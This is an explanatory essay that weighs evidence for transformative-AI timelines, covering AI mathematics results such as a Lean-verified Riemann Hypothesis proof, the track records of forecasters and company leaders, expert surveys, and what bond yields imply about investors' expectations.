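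A good case that AI progress will stall because one method is reaching its limits also has to include a reason why no other method will take over. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had levelled off. He may have been right, but companies had also started training models to reason step by step, and progress continued.

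### "Language models cannot do X"

People often share examples of AI systems failing at easy tasks. With millions of conversations a day, somebody is bound to find an absurd mistake, so a single example has a likelihood ratio very close to 1. An example is more useful when it comes with an error rate, and more useful still if newer models keep making the same error.

A claim about mechanism is different because it explains why the failure should last. One popular claim was that language models only recombine what they have memorized and so could never produce new knowledge. This claim looked fairly plausible in October 2025. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had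 only found existing papers. The problems counted as "open" because Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, didn't know of a solution.

The barrier fell about seven months later, in May 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* added results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. A much lower barrier had fallen earlier. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that only five years ago every AI system struggled with simple word problems from primary school.

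It can be hard to tell why a model failed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, once there were enough discs. Giving the models the solution method didn't help, which could mean that they can't follow a procedure. Critics replied that the models ran out of room to write the answer, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disc and reaches 32,767 for fifteen. If the critics are right, a model with more room should be able to solve puzzles with more discs, which wouldn't be expected if the problem is following a procedure.

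The main claim of this kind today is about continual learning. A person gets better at a job over months, whereas a language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training. It can write notes and read them later, but that may be a poor substitute for experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025). If he is right, models should keep failing at jobs that take months to learn, however well they do on short tests.

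Even so, Patel gave AI an even chance of learning on the job as easily as a person by 2032, so he is arguing only that transformative AI will take longer. If models would still lack this ability today in 85% of the worlds where transformative AI arrives by 2035, and in 97% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 0.88, which lowers a 20% forecast to 18%. If the problem remained in 2030 despite serious efforts to solve it, the two figures might be 30% and 80%, and the same forecast would fall to under 9%. The argument matters less for automating AI research, where a company can retrain its own models every few months, than for automating work such as accounting, where an assistant has to learn one firm's habits within a week.

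### How many attempts lay behind the headline

Successes need the same treatment as failures. When OpenAI announced its ten results and said that each had cost less than $2,000 to find, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

A test with a fixed list of problems avoids this difficulty. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a test of ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI believed that at least five or six of its internal model's attempts were probably right. Its staff had done this work in a week and admitted that the method left a lot to be desired.

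On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. This time it disclosed the number of problems tried, about 4,000. The success rate was about 9%, or about 6% counting only the results that Leech and colleagues list as claimed full solutions (63% of the total). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average compute use at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. A spokesperson said that nearly all the results came from one agent with one instruction, though some took several tries, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*.

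Many of the results still need checking. About 42% come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts close to his field. He found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

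At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) said more than half of the proofs were still unverified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most to be correct or fixable, but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve. Without that list, nobody can tell whether the model fails on the hardest problems, on whole branches of mathematics, or more or less at random.

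The successes still count at a 9% success rate, because each is a correct proof that solves a problem human experts had left unsolved. The rate measures how reliable the system is, and how much that matters depends on whether someone can check the answers easily. Suppose a system gets a certain kind of problem right one time in ten, independently on each try. With a perfect automatic checker, fifty tries give the user a 99.5% chance of finding a correct answer. Without one, the user has fifty answers, about five of them right, and can't tell which. Mathematicians can use Lean to check proofs, but a company planning a factory or a drug trial has no comparable checker.

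Even Lean checks only the statement someone gives it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, after running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. In October, OpenAI announced work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics site, rejects the claim that this work solves half of the prize problem and calls the announcement a publicity stunt.

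Developers can also improve their odds of success by choosing which problem to attempt. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing power into the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Human mathematicians were already closing in on Navier–Stokes, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Martin Hairer as saying that everyone expected it to be the next to fall. Success on a problem that was already close to being solved is less surprising than the problem's fame suggests.

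### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code.

The proof has passed every check so far. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's standard mathematics library.) Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis experts had already vetted. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no added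 assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and found no errors.

Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft explanation that still depends on thirteen statements it doesn't prove outright. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed this Millennium problem as unsolved on 22 November. That is no reason to doubt the proof, because the rules for the institute's million-dollar prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) explains.

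Much less is public about the attempts. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge says that serious work began on 6 October, that he and Claude tried several approaches, and that the breakthrough came on 15 November. He chose the direction of the research but says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the work produced over 250,000 pages. None of these accounts gives the number of failed runs or lists the other problems Anthropic tried.

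Selection is a smaller worry here than with OpenAI's 4,000 problems, because people had singled out the Riemann Hypothesis in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called it the result that people had named beforehand as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Nor was the result widely expected. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. (A rival 900-page proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, is still under review. If it holds up, the problem was within human reach too.)

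Suppose AI had a 15% chance of proving the hypothesis in 2026 if transformative AI was coming by 2035, and a 6% chance if it wasn't. The proof would then be 2.5 times as likely in the first case, which raises a 20% forecast of transformative AI by 2035 to 38%. The 15% and 6% are invented, but they fit the superforecasters' low expectations, and they make the proof far stronger evidence than anyone's pension decisions.

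The ratio could be smaller for two reasons. Someone who had already revised her forecast after OpenAI's October release should have found the November proof less surprising. If she then thought the proof 30% likely in the first case and 20% likely in the second, the ratio would be only 1.5. The other reason is that skill in mathematics may not carry over to other work. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the proof would be strong evidence about mathematics and perhaps about parts of AI research, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy. A comparable success on a long, messy task chosen by an outsider, with every failed run published, would be stronger evidence about transformative AI.

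## Forecasts by experts, forecasters and company leaders

Almost nobody forecast how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. Still, most readers can't judge the technology themselves and have to rely on forecasters to some extent, and some forecasters deserve more trust than others.

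### When somebody else's forecast is evidence

A forecast is evidence only if the forecaster would probably have given a different answer if the facts were different. That takes relevant knowledge, and few people have all of it. Someone who trains language models may know a lot about next year's models but no more than most people about how quickly hospitals adopt new software. Field, Douglas and Krueger, in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff see new models before the public does, so they may know more. But they chose to work there, and many hold shares in their employer, which could also explain the difference.

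A scored record shows whether someone's knowledge produces good forecasts. Superforecasters earned their name through such records, mostly on questions about world events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That is impressive, but a forecast about 2047 looks much further ahead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best AI systems about level with the median superforecaster. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that nobody yet knows how much of this skill carries over to less conventional questions.

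Forecasters also influence each other. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025), a sceptical essay, describes AI forecasting as a subculture of people "saying increasingly small numbers to each other". If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, then averaging n of them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasts is only as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent ones, and the average of 1,580 is only as accurate as the average of 2. A bigger survey gives a more accurate picture of what researchers believe, but it can't remove a mistake they share.

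Finally, a forecaster may gain from giving a particular answer. If a chief executive would announce that AGI is three years away whether or not that is true, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Two questions, 56 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. It collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so the respondents hadn't seen the past two years' progress. The survey probably also under-represents staff at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

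AI Impacts asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation would become fully automatable. The table gives the years by which the researchers thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

| Survey round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
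| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

As noted earlier, there shouldn't be a gap in this direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, describes the AI Impacts question as asking when occupations become *automatable*, which could happen before anyone bought the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but that would explain a gap only if AI Impacts had asked when employers will replace everyone.

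*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants got the two questions in that round, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual gave inconsistent answers. The wording alone seems to have moved the group's answer by decades. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of specific jobs, such as surgeon or plumber, while "every task" stays abstract. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

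The same survey gives both 2042 and 2098 as dates when researchers expect human-level AI. Each date also depends on some choices by the analyst. Respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities, and Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that the analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. The choice of average can matter a lot. If five researchers name 2030, 2035, 2040, 2090 and 2150, the median is 2040 but the mean is 2069.

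Changes between survey rounds are more informative than the dates, because the wording stays nearly the same. The all-tasks date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. All three revisions moved the date earlier, which hints that researchers react too slowly to progress, although three revisions would all go the same way one time in four if each were equally likely to go either way. The biggest jump, from 2022 to 2023, followed the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023, so asking different people could explain part of the jump.

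Researchers in a newer survey gave much earlier dates, but for an easier milestone. The website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years.

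Two-thirds of the sample therefore expect AGI within five years or think it already exists, but this doesn't show that researchers' forecasts have moved from 2042 to about 2030. A machine could meet the Cybernews definition without being able to lay bricks, let alone lay them more cheaply than a bricklayer. With 103 respondents, a share near one half also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. And 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe this while also expecting AGI within five years or thinking it already exists.

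### The expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts (AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists) and, separately, superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both figures are based on the demanding definition of AGI given earlier and on the assumption that AGI comes before 2100. The panellists were also forecasting when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

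For an earlier question of this kind, panellists forecast which description of AI progress their colleagues would choose in 2030. The Institute at first reported the answers as if they were plain probabilities, but corrected this after readers objected, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. If everyone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and everyone would recognize it, then either nearly all panellists will end up choosing "rapid" or nearly none will, so a 30% chance of rapid progress doesn't mean that 30% of them should be expected to choose it.

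The spring survey also had a question closer to transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that compares technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would reach the level of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would reach the level above, for which the scale's example is the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of something like transformative AI, and superforecasters gave about 32%. Yet the experts' AGI medians, as calculated earlier, imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

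This difference arises partly because a few very high answers can raise an average but hardly affect a median. AI might also become as important as agriculture without outperforming the top 10% of professionals in every office job. Still, a journalist could accurately report either 20% or 35% as the experts' forecast for the end of the 2030s, depending on which question she picked.

Metaculus members choose their own questions and can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site's forecast dates reflect news that a survey misses. Each question has published criteria for settling it. But members can usually see the crowd's estimate before entering their own, so their forecasts provide less independent evidence than the same number made separately. Their track records also come mostly from questions that resolve within months or a few years.

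### Who has been right so far

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, checked 18 months of forecasts against what had happened. The forecasts came from his own March 2025 article, the Institute's panel (which he joined that August), the *AI 2027* scenario and company leaders. They included predictions of scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. They also included predictions of the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes four times out of five.

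| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | mostly lower than Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion (all leading companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

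Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Three of his own formal forecasts fell within the range he gave, and the two that missed were much too low. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

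The results clearly suggest that the forecasts were too low, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Todd chose the questions and graded himself. Most of the forecasts were also about things that depend on the same trend, so when that trend held, they were all too low together. He also graded forecasts for December in October, when a score or revenue figure could already have shown that a forecast was too low, but a forecast that looked too high still had two months to come true.

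The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias in its own experts. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025, in which the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that this score meant solving five problems out of 15, so a couple of lucky solutions could have made a big difference. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the same period. In the spring survey, the median expert and superforecaster expected the 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

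The Institute's older forecasts show the same pattern. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. By the rule for odds, that is a moderate reason to trust experts over superforecasters on similar questions.

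People who expected AGI soon made more accurate forecasts of benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too high for one software benchmark (88%, against a result of 81%) and too low for a cybersecurity one (62%, against 82%). But even these forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but only about 0.6% did.

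The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the other direction. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that pace, two years of the scenario would take just over three years. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%, at which the same two years would take about 27 to 34 months.

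The AI Futures Project also admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The project was again assessing its own forecasts, although it had published so many specific numbers that they were easy to check. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

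### From benchmark scores to transformative AI

The Epoch AI analysis directly tests whether accurate benchmark forecasts support short timelines. Forecasters who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later, so accuracy in that survey did not favor either timeline. The test was narrow because 90% of the forecasters expected the milestone by 2040, which left very few with much longer timelines.

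The result makes sense because forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still expect AGI decades apart. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reflect real progress. Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, but he asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So over the same 18 months, many people underestimated test scores but were right about the economy.

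Forecasts of more distant events can stay untested for years while easier ones are resolved. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of its eight major predictions, three were on track by mid-2026, one was clearly wrong, and four were open or too early to grade. Disagreements about what happens after AI can do research are particularly hard to settle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon allow six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters have the better record on elections and wars, while the experts did better on the Olympiad, but neither record establishes which group is right about this question.

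Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a forecaster with short timelines would do well on benchmark questions 60% of the time if transformative AI were coming by 2035 and 45% of the time if it weren't. Her success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, which raises a 20% probability of transformative AI by 2035 to 25%. It is much stronger evidence against forecasts whose reasoning it contradicts. It removes the basis for a forecast of the 2060s that assumed benchmark progress would stall, but not for one that assumed companies and governments would change slowly.

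### Do company leaders exaggerate?

Company leaders predict much faster progress than most experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' claims about superintelligence. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

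Todd found that company leaders' past forecasts had been only a little too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Many people dismiss such forecasts as hype because they help a company attract investors and staff. That gives leaders a motive to exaggerate, but we can only tell how much they exaggerate by checking their old forecasts.

Other scorecards show much worse results. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as wrong. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five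 years. The website counted this as wrong because the number of radiologists grew, although Hinton's prediction was also about how well the software would work, not only about what hospitals would do. The site also picks "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the most extreme, and five is a very small sample.

Amodei's missed prediction is compatible with Todd's verdict. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Amodei as saying that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A prediction that comes true a year late is wrong if scored yes or no, but Todd's rule would allow for the delay.

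Musk's record is worse. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, he promised fully self-driving cars within about a year. Those forecasts were no help in estimating when the cars would arrive. The same commenter accuses Amodei of a milder version of this, for saying in 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away and giving the same estimate some 20 months later. Because their records differ, company leaders' forecasts shouldn't be trusted or dismissed as a group.

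Sceptics' forecasts need the same scrutiny. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, correctly predicted that no single AI system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025. But he was wrong about mathematics. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress that followed, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

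The leaders may have a good short-term record because they have already seen the next model. That helps a lot with a forecast for six months ahead and much less with one for ten years. Stretching the time to Amodei's "2026 or 2027" by Todd's factor of one to three gives a range from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033. But Todd got that factor from shorter and narrower predictions, and it may be far too small for AGI.

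### Using a forecast without counting its evidence twice

Forecasters mostly look at the same public evidence as everyone else. In Epoch AI's survey, many of the people who explained their revenue forecasts said they were extrapolating past trends. A reader who studies those trends and then treats the forecasts as separate evidence is counting much of the evidence twice.

Suppose a reader gives transformative AI by 2035 a 20% chance, then raises this to 33% because of benchmark trends, a likelihood ratio of 2. Then an expert tells her he puts it at 50%. If he also started at 20%, all his evidence together has a ratio of 4. A factor of 2 comes from the trends she has already counted, so only the remaining factor of 2 is new to her, and it should raise her estimate to 50% at most. Applying the full ratio of 4 to her 33% would count the trends twice and take her to 67%, well above the expert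 himself. If she only half trusts the rest of his reasoning, a ratio of about 1.4 would take her to 41%.

She often won't know what an expert's forecast is based on. In that case, averaging it with her own is safer than multiplying, and here the average is about 42%. With a group of experts, she should look at the whole spread of their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so a single quoted forecast depends largely on which expert was chosen.

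She can add to a forecast only evidence that came out after it. A forecast from December 2024 can't include AI's later results in mathematics, such as the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. If she starts with a 30% forecast from that month and multiplies its odds by a made-up ratio of 2.5 for those results, she gets 52%. If she did the same with a forecast from the end of November 2026, she would count the results twice, because the forecaster already knew about them. She also can't add METR's report to the AI Futures Project's November revision, which was largely a response to it.

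Track records can lead to the same mistake. If she raises her forecast because AI did unexpectedly well on mathematics and programming, then raises it again because experts keep underestimating AI, she counts much of the same evidence twice, since the experts' underestimates are largely about those same results. She can use the results to update an old forecast or to correct the experts' next one, as long as she doesn't apply both adjustments to the same forecast.

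## What interest rates and share prices imply

Investors lose money if they are wrong about the future, while people who answer surveys about AI usually lose nothing. The price investors will pay for a thirty-year government bond depends on what they expect to happen over those thirty years. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond prices therefore reflect investors' expectations about transformative AI, and that investors did not expect it soon.

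Their argument is about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to be dead. If many people expect either outcome, fewer of them will lend, and borrowers will have to offer more interest. Expecting transformative AI soon should therefore push up long-term real rates, whether people think it will go well or badly.

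### The formula

The argument rests on a standard equation called the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written separately, it becomes:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is how much less people value something because it comes a year later. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Economists often set this aversion to 1, an assumption called logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With 1% impatience, 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, a common benchmark for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%.

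When growth is uncertain, the correct real rate comes from working out what people would pay for a bond. Putting average growth into the formula gives the wrong rate. For example, a 20% chance of 30% growth and an 80% chance of 2% growth average out at 7.6%, which would give a real rate of 8.6%. Suppose instead that a bond pays $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, and all rates compound continuously.

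- With 2% growth, people end the decade 1.22 times as rich, so a dollar is worth 82 cents to them. Ten years of impatience reduce that to 74 cents. The bond costs $74, which is a return of 3% a year.
- With 30% growth, people end up 20 times as rich and a dollar is worth only 5 cents. If this has a 20% chance, a dollar is worth about 66 cents on average, or 60 cents after impatience. The bond costs $60 and returns about 5.1% a year.
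- With 2% growth and a 20% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, the bond is worth 80% of $74, or $59. The rate rises by about 2.2 points, to 5.2%.

Explosive growth and extinction have almost the same effect on interest rates because both make a future dollar nearly worthless. In this model, a 20% chance of either can add at most about 2.2 points to the ten-year rate. It will usually add less, because transformative AI might arrive late in the decade. For example, if the 20% chance of a switch to 30% growth is spread evenly over the ten years, the rate rises only to about 4.4%, because a boom that starts in year nine leaves little time to get rich.

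### Timelines and actual yields

Chow and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation for several timelines. They assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30%. The extinction probability had little effect on the result in their main case, where raising it from 0% to 100% increased the thirty-year real rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

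| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (their main case, from a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

At the end of 2022, thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 1.6%, meaning that someone who bought one at that day's price and held it to the end would earn 1.6% a year above inflation. Real interest rates had never risen above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the bond market was making an enormous mistake.

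This is much stronger evidence against short timelines than against longer ones. Even with no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8%, more than a percentage point above the actual yield, because it leaves out things like saving for emergencies. An error of that size couldn't hide an extra 6.5 points, but it could easily hide half a point. So if the model is roughly right, investors in 2022 did not think transformative AI was likely within ten years, though they may well have given it a 10% chance by 2043.

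*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) also tests whether real rates follow growth expectations in practice. It measures real rates using inflation-linked bonds where these existed and, for a wider group of up to 89 countries, by subtracting professional forecasters' inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. Real rates were higher where expected growth was higher, and the two tended to rise together. Real rates also rose when a wave of valuable new patents improved growth prospects, which suggests that the expectations were raising rates.

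But those growth expectations moved by fractions of a percentage point, and the paper excluded any change of more than half a point between surveys to avoid outliers. Nobody has observed how real rates behave when investors expect 30% growth.

The evidence on extinction is more indirect, because it comes from people facing their own deaths. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills in middle age, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

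### Rates have risen, but apparently not because of AI

Real rates have risen since 2020. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate, the short-term real rate at which the American economy would settle after temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025. By the table above, that is close to what a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add, so the rise might seem to show that investors had started to take the possibility seriously.

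Christensen and Rudebusch tested this by adding up the changes in four daily estimates of the natural rate over the three days around each major AI release. If AI news had caused the rise, those days should account for much of it. Instead, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about 20% of the rise, and US Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. They call the rise a puzzle. Three-day windows would miss investors who slowly changed their minds about AI over several years, but the result does not support reading the extra percentage point as a forecast of transformative AI.

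Halperin doesn't seem to think that investors share Silicon Valley's growth expectations yet. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he discussed why those expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

### Yields fall when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that US government bond yields fell around major AI model releases, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument implies that good news about AI should raise real yields. The paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and follows yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. At some maturities, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six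 weeks. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that a change as extreme as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time over the 30 trading days either side. The evidence of an effect is therefore fairly good for the shorter window and much weaker for the longer one.

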